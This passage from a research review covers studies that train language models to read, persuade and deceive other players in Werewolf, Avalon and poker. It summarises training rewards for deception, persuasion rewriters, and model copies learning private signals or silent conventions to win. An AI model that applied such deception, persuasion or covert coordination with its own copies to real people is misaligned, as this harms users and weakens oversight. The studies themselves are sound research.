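The paper doesn't give the number of games. If each win rate came from 100 games, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about six points, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. The average gain of about eight points is more reliable. The instructions provide a method but no answers, which suggests the models had some unused skill. Influencing other players without reading them made Qwen3-4B play worse, perhaps because it persuaded its teammates to vote for the wrong players.

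Zhang and colleagues then trained a single model to play every member of one side, with each copy seeing only what its own role allowed. The reward was a weighted sum:

reward = reading + influence + useful events − unreadable answers − leaked secrets.

Reading is the average score for identifying hidden roles. For the good side in Werewolf, influence measures how far other players follow the model in voting against a werewolf. Useful events include removing a werewolf from the game. Winning earns no reward, and Zhang and colleagues recorded it separately as a test.

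| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | About 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Nine-player Werewolf | About 10% | 95% to 100% |
| Avalon | Near zero | 65% to 75% |

These gains are far larger than those from instructions alone, as we would expect from a gap in the training data. But the graphs show progress as a fraction of the run, so readers can't see how many games the improvement took. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the model slowly learned a new skill or quickly recovered one it already had.

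Winning is also not fully independent of the reward, because the good side wins Werewolf by removing the werewolves and each removal is rewarded. This is a sensible way to train, but getting better at reading other players and persuading them may not account for the whole rise in wins. A run that rewarded only the useful events would show how much they contributed.

The comparison with outcome-only training has a similar problem, because the model controlled one player in the first experiments and a whole team in these. Zhang and colleagues say that preliminary runs with winning as the reward were also unstable in the team setting, but they give no figures.

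Another concern with teams made of one model is that training can create signals that only the copies understand. Sarkar and colleagues saw this when they trained all the crewmates together. The crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent during discussions, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted the speaker out. They won nearly every game in the first round of training without any real deduction. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by giving one crewmate's seat to a fixed model that had already learned to identify the imposter, so the others could not rely on everyone sharing their convention. Zhang and colleagues describe no such safeguard.

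### Nine opponents, but no baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the trained team had learned only to beat its practice opponents. The team played the good side in 100 games of nine-player Werewolf against each of nine models, which played the werewolves.

| Model playing the werewolves | Good side's wins | Werewolf identification (F1) | Werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.638 | 90.8% |
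| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.643 | 84.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 0.572 | 78.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 0.599 | 80.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 0.606 | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.577 | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 0.596 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.554 | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 0.523 | 62.1% |

The trained team beat all nine opponents, so it can't have relied entirely on a quirk of one of them. But seven of the nine are Qwen models, so the range of opponents is narrower than it looks. The lowest win rate came against one of the other two.

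The paper doesn't report how the untrained model did against the same nine opponents. The model won about 10% of its games at the start of training, which suggests a large improvement, but those games were against the training opponent. Some of the missing figures may already exist, because for a later comparison the untrained model played against werewolves controlled by Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus, which are both in the table. Zhang and colleagues report ratings of those games but not who won.

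The good players may still have been recognising one another by a private signal. This could explain why Qwen3.7-Max did hardly better as the werewolves than the much smaller Qwen3-4B, since such a signal wouldn't depend on how well the werewolves lied. Any such signal was probably weak, because a perfect one would have brought the identification scores close to 1. Replacing one or two of the good players with a different model would show how much the team depends on its members being copies of the same model.

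Even without these doubts, the result would mainly be evidence of skill at reading other players and coordinating with them. The good side wins by finding liars and agreeing on whom to remove, and seldom needs to bluff.

Zhang and colleagues also had evaluators rate complete games from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had played. The average overall rating rose from 1.43 for the untrained model to 2.52 for the trained one, and the average for strategic correctness from 1.21 to 2.38. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the trained model's team won most of its games despite its low strategy rating, it may have been winning in ways the evaluators didn't consider good play.

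The paper is unclear about who rated the games. It says that invited people gave all 178 ratings, but it also refers to a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the opponents, and repeats its analysis without that opponent to rule out bias. A language model therefore probably rated some of the games. The scalable evaluation covered 74 pairs of games, so if a model rated each of those 148 games once, people gave only 30 of the ratings.

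### Training the deceivers

Two other projects trained models in deceptive roles. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B play every role in Werewolf against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, and players eliminated early had their reward cut by a quarter. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

This is only a partial exception to the failures of outcome-only rewards, because the training needed three kinds of help. The model first imitated games played by human experts. GPT-5 then checked every message during training and withheld the reward from any that were unnatural or poorly formatted, or that showed no reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also stopped the training when it began to go wrong. Without these measures, training easily failed. One reason is that somebody always wins when a model plays itself,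 so the winning side's strategy is rewarded even if the game was full of nonsense.

Imitating the experts may have taught the model to lie, and the two win rates don't separate the effect of imitation from that of the later practice. Jiang and colleagues also found that werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This suggests that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but it doesn't show that training made concealment more common.

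Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, rewarded influence one message at a time. (This is a different group from the one behind the October 2026 paper.) A large model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests, drafts a message, and a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B rewrites it to be more persuasive. During training, the large model also lists three replies it would like from the next player and three it would not. A third model stands in for that player and estimates how likely each reply is after the rewritten message. The reward is

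sum of log probabilities of the wanted replies − sum of log probabilities of the unwanted replies.

When a whole team used the rewriter, the evil side's win rate in Avalon rose from 16% to 50% over 50 games per setting. In mixed teams, where only some players had the rewriter, it rose from 16.0% to 30.9%. A smaller gain is to be expected in mixed teams, so the difference doesn't prove that copies of the rewriter were signalling to one another. The evil side wins largely by deception, so these gains are good evidence that training can improve deception. The large model still planned what to say, so the small one learned persuasion more than strategy.

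*The Stackelberg Speaker* also includes games with people, which the October 2026 paper lacks. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. People cast an average of 1.58 votes per game against a basic AI player, and 1.08 when that player used the rewriter. These averages combine honest and deceptive roles, but they suggest that the training helped with more than fooling other models.

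### Poor rewards and fixed limits

*The Stackelberg Speaker* also tested directly how much the reward matters. In one version, it rewarded the rewriter only for making unwanted replies less likely, and kept the model, games and training method the same.

| Reward for the rewriter | Villagers' wins | Werewolves' wins | Avalon evil side's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 18% | 80% | 16% |
| Fewer unwanted replies | 18% | 80% | 20% |
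| More wanted replies | 46% | 82% | 42% |
| Both | 52% | 88% | 50% |

The results with the first and third rewards show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to persuade. A researcher who had tried only the second reward would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that it can't. The same caution applies to Dai and colleagues' failed run with outcome-only rewards in Leduc.

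Before attributing a failed run to the model's limitations, researchers can test the reward separately. Starting from a fixed position, they can have a player make a strong move in some games and a weak move in others, then count how many games it takes for the average rewards to differ. If a few dozen games are enough, as they should be for the Assassin's guess, the reward gives the model something to learn from. If it takes 10,000 games and the training run has only 2,000, the run will probably fail regardless of the model's ability.

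A skill-specific reward also has to measure the right skill, which is harder for bluffing than for reading other players. The game program records who the werewolves are, so it can mark a guess as right or wrong. It can't score a lie this way, because a lie's value depends on who believes it and what they do next. Rewarding changed votes comes close to measuring bluffing, but it can also teach a model to write longer messages or exploit one listener's habits.

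Zhang and colleagues define a reward for the werewolf side, based on whether good players suspect one another and avoid voting for werewolves, but they report no nine-player results for werewolves trained with it. Testing those werewolves could measure bluffing much more directly than the good side's victories do. Trained and untrained werewolves would need to face the same villagers, including some played by models not used in training, and each trained werewolf would need at least one untrained teammate to discourage private signals. Villagers could vote before and after each false claim, as players do in the Avalon test, so that researchers could measure how many votes each lie changed.

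## Whether a trained skill carries over to other games and tests

Zhang and colleagues' trained team beat opponents it had not practised against, but it was still playing Werewolf. The model that Zhuang and colleagues trained had trouble even within poker, when GPT-4 made a kind of bet that was rare in the training data. A model may improve by learning habits that work in one game without learning to bluff or predict opponents in general. To tell the difference, researchers have to test it on new games and on tasks that aren't games. Some researchers report wide gains in these tests, and others report almost none.

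### Self-play in SPIRAL

In self-play, one model plays every side of a game, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely. The opponent improves along with the model, so the model can't keep winning by exploiting one fixed weakness. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. A "base" model has been pretrained but has had little training in following instructions.

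Self-play can become unstable when one seat has an advantage. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so ordinary training would reward that player's moves even when they were poor. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the results for each seat in each game and reward only the difference from it:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest result

advantage = latest result − new average.

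If the first player has been averaging +0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw gives the first player an advantage of −0.38 and the second +0.38. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, training on the three games raised the model's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on games outside its training, including Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling, and Truth and Deception, in which one player knows a fact and tries to mislead the other about it. The table shows how often each model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

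| Practice | Kuhn poker | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 0.2% | 49.6% | 18.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 97.6% | 79.9% | 52.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 98.8% | 81.6% | 52.7% |
| Trading | 16.8% | 98.6% | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| All three | 53.9% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 59.5% |
| *None, but trained to follow instructions* | 48.5% | 97.6% | 75.5% | 57.6% |

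Instruction training explains most of the apparent transfer. In the last row, an instruction-trained model with no game practice did almost as well as the model that had practised all three games. The untrained base model won less often at Kuhn poker than a player who moves at random (31.3%), so it probably had trouble giving legal moves.

Truth and Deception is the closest test of bluffing. Training on Kuhn poker raised the win rate in this game by 32 points, but training on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, raised it by 30. When the three specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the poker specialist won least often. These results give no sign that practice at bluffing with cards helped the model mislead others in conversation.

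The evidence is better for transfer to similar games. In a version of Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three, the model trained on all three games won 50.1% of the time, only slightly less than in the original. A model that had imitated a stronger player's games dropped from 43.6% to 28.6%. Win rates don't show whether either model bluffed at the right rate, though. In one discouraging example of reasoning that Liu and colleagues print, the model holds a jack and considers betting because its opponent calls aggressively, which is actually a reason not to bluff.

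### MARSHAL and the move from Kuhn to Leduc

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-4B, which could already reason and follow instructions. They trained it on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They then tested it on harder, related games: Connect Four, Leduc poker and a larger version of Hanabi.

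Yuan and colleagues also compare each result with the average for the same seat, but they give every turn its own score:

advantage of a turn = rewards from that turn to the end − average of such sums for that seat.

Suppose a Hanabi player earns a point on the second turn and none afterwards. The first two turns share the credit for that point, and the third gets none.

The poker opponents played an exact equilibrium in Kuhn poker and a close approximation of one in Leduc. The table gives each model's result in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

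| Practice | Kuhn poker | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.145 | −0.660 |
| Tic-tac-toe | −0.131 | −0.610 |
| Small Hanabi | −0.127 | −0.570 |
| Kuhn poker | −0.105 | −0.394 |
| All three | −0.128 | −0.485 |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 28.7% in new games, on a scale from the worst result observed to the best possible. It attributes this figure to Leduc, but in its raw results the gain over the untrained model in that game is about 16 points. The 28.7 points match the trained model's lead over a model trained with SPIRAL, which did worse at Leduc than the untrained model.

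Training on Kuhn poker reduced the loss in Leduc poker by 0.27 chips a hand, compared with 0.05 for training on tic-tac-toe and 0.09 for Hanabi. If a Leduc hand typically wins or loses about three chips and each model played 1,000 hands from each seat, the standard error of these differences is about 0.09. The gain from Kuhn training is therefore unlikely to be luck, and is the best evidence in either paper that practice at one poker game helps with another.

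This result is not good evidence about bluffing. Never bluffing does not lower a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent in Kuhn poker, so the models must have lost through plain mistakes, such as calling with a jack, and improved by making fewer of them. In Leduc, too, a player can improve against an equilibrium opponent by making fewer such mistakes.

Some of the poker gain may come from learning to control answer length rather than from skill at cards. Yuan and colleagues penalised long answers during training, because a model that ran past the length limit lost the game. They varied this penalty for the tic-tac-toe specialist. With no penalty it scored 28.6 on the Leduc scale, below the untrained model's 38. It scored 43.0 with the usual penalty and 50.5 with double the penalty. Changing the penalty thus moved the poker score by up to 21.9 points, more than the 16 points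 added by practice on all three games.

Skill at Kuhn poker also didn't guarantee skill at Leduc poker. When Yuan and colleagues removed either the separate scores for turns or the separate averages for seats, the poker specialist played Kuhn about as well as before. But it lost 0.73 to 0.76 chips a hand in Leduc, more than the model lost without practice.

Practice against a fixed opponent did more harm. A model that practised Kuhn poker only against the equilibrium strategy lost every game of tic-tac-toe. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to its practice. Even random moves should earn an occasional draw, so the model was probably giving moves the program couldn't accept. It still scored 86% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the untrained model's 88%, so it had kept its general ability to reason.

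### Theory of mind as a set of questions

Opponent prediction depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including when their beliefs are false. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested whether reinforcement fine-tuning could teach this ability to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Sarangi and Salam used three sets of questions, with 900 training examples from each. HiToM has stories built from templates, in which people move objects while others are out of the room. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some people miss information. ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult. They trained seven models, one for every combination of the three sets, and rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

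| Test | Untrained, told to reason step by step | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM, trained on HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| FANToM, trained on FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| ExploreToM, trained on ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM, a set used only for testing | 59.2% | 56.9% to 61.8% |
| FANToM questions that ask for a list of people | 43.0% | 40.9% to 45.9% |

The first three rows show results for models trained on one set, and the last two show the range across all seven models. The list questions are the most informative because they concern the same kind of conversation as the training questions and require the same knowledge of who heard what, yet a model that scored 91.5% on the original questions scored only 40.9% on the lists. The OpenToM test has 600 questions, which is too few to rule out a gain of a few points but enough to rule out one as large as the gains on familiar questions.

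The FANToM gain may overstate what the model learned. Sarangi and Salam describe the training task as a choice between two answers, so guessing should get about half right. A model that scores 27% is systematically wrong, and reversing its answers would raise its score to 73%.

Results on HiToM are the main evidence that the models learned patterns in the data. The order of a HiToM question is the number of nested beliefs in it, so "Where does Anne think the ball is?" is first-order and "Where does Ben think Anne thinks it is?" is second-order. Higher orders should be harder, and for the untrained model they mostly were. After training on orders one to three, accuracy rose with the order, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data. Training only on fourth-order questions cut first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 35.0%.

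A person who can follow four layers of belief can usually follow one. Sarangi and Salam infer that the model found a regularity in the story templates that becomes more useful with more layers of belief. This is plausible, but they don't identify the regularity. Testing the same model on templates rewritten to remove a suspected shortcut would provide more direct evidence.

### Larger models and other hidden-role games

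*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites all three of these papers and tests transfer with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models first imitated winning players in Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, then practised against Gemma-3-27B with a reward that depended on winning. The table shows their wins against the same opponent in Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, three hidden-role games they had not practised.

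| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| 4 billion | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| 32 billion | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

Comparing the last two columns removes most of the effect of learning the answer format, because imitation training had already taught it. The 4-billion-parameter model's 15-point gain is therefore more convincing than SPIRAL's gains over a base model, but it came from a favourable run. A repeat of the same training reached 51.4% after 60 steps and fell to 38.1% by step 180. Ten shorter runs with a lighter method averaged 45.8%.

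The results by role bear more directly on deception. They combine the practised and unpractised games for the 4-billion model.

| Role and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden player, against a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

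The model got better at finding hidden players whichever opponent it faced. It also got much better at hiding from Gemma, but no better at hiding from Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced before, so it had apparently learned what would fool Gemma in particular. He et al. also tested the models on 17 games of several types and found no significant change at any model size in the games they class as bluffing games.

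### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Sarangi and Salam's 7-billion-parameter model was larger than the 4-billion-parameter models that improved at new games, and the gains in He and colleagues' work don't rise steadily with size.

The type of task probably matters more. Self-play keeps producing new positions, and the opponent changes as the model improves. Sarangi and Salam's models saw at most 2,700 fixed questions, ten times each, so they had more opportunity to learn quirks of the wording. How similar the test is to the training task also matters, although similarity is hard to measure. Five-card Kuhn poker looks very close to the three-card game, and Truth and Deception looks far from it. But in FANToM, a seemingly small change from two-choice questions to lists was enough to stop transfer.

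Third, the papers compare their trained models with different baselines. Sarangi and Salam's untrained model scored 29.6% on the list questions with a plain prompt and 43.0% when told to reason step by step. Compared with the plain-prompt score alone, all seven trained models would appear to have gained 11 to 16 points on a format they had never practised. Liu and colleagues' base model is a similarly weak baseline. Much of the reported transfer may therefore come from a general habit of reasoning before answering and replying in the right form, which is useful in any game, rather than from skill at predicting opponents.

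To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same supply of new Leduc hands, one by playing them and the other by answering questions about what the opponent holds and will do next. Both copies, along with an untrained copy given a good prompt, would then play a new game and answer questions about it. If both trained copies improved on both tests, the small, fixed question sets probably caused the theory-of-mind failure. If only the copy that had played improved, acting in a game would seem to teach something that answering questions does not.

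### An experiment on bluffing itself

None of these studies measured whether a model that had learned to bluff at the right rate in one game could find the right rate in another. Testing this would first require training a model on Leduc with many different bet sizes, using a solver's probabilities or adaptive opponents, until its exploitability was low. If that training failed, the model would have no bluffing skill to transfer.

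The second game should use different rules and words. For example, a seller draws an item that is equally likely to be genuine or fake. The seller can offer it without comment, which scores nothing, or claim it is genuine. If the buyer accepts the claim, the seller wins one point from the buyer. If the buyer inspects the item, the seller wins two points for a genuine item and loses three for a fake.

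The seller should always make the claim for a genuine item. Let p be how often they also make it for a fake. Their average score is

(1 + p)/2 if the buyer accepts every claim, and

1 − 3p/2 if the buyer inspects every claim.

A buyer who knows p chooses whichever is lower, so the seller does best where the two are equal, at p = 1/4.

| Fakes that the seller calls genuine | Best reply by the buyer | Seller's average | Shortfall from the best possible |
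|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept every claim | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One in four | Accepting and inspecting are equally good | 0.625 | 0 |
| One in three | Inspect every claim | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| All | Inspect every claim | −0.5 | 1.125 |

The shortfall is the seller's part of the exploitability. A model that memorised "one in three" from Kuhn poker would do exactly as badly here as one that never lied. The tester can also change the penalty for a discovered fake. The right rate is 1/(penalty + 1), so it rises from one in four to one in two when the penalty falls from three points to one. A model with the general skill should adjust without further training, while a model that had only become more willing to bluff would lie more often at every penalty.

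The poker-trained model needs three comparisons: an untrained copy with a good prompt, a copy with equal practice at tic-tac-toe, and a copy trained on the selling game itself. All of them should first practise giving legal moves in the new game, with rewards unrelated to the result. The amount of transfer is then

(shortfall after tic-tac-toe − shortfall after poker) / (shortfall after tic-tac-toe − shortfall after the selling game).

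If these shortfalls were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, poker practice would have provided 80% of the benefit of direct practice.

The tester can test opponent prediction by adding buyers with fixed habits. Lying about a fake is worthwhile only if the buyer accepts more than three quarters of claims, so the model should always lie to a buyer who accepts 90% and never to one who accepts 60%. The tester should also repeat the matches with the record of earlier rounds hidden, as Murgoci and colleagues did.

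A model could also make a false claim by accident, if it misread its item. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores bluffing, has a language model read each player's reasoning, because a planned bluff and a careless bet with a weak hand look the same in a list of moves. In the selling game, the tester can ask the model what it holds. Replacing "genuine" and "fake" with neutral labels would show whether reluctance to lie in words was lowering the rate.

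A model that passed could move on to a longer game such as Bluff, which *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses to study deception. A player places cards face down and claims that they are all of a certain rank, and the opponent can challenge. The program can check each claim against the cards, so the tester can still count the false ones. Calculating exploitability would be harder because the players' hands and the pile keep changing, but the tester could train a new opponent against the model and measure how much that opponent learned to win.
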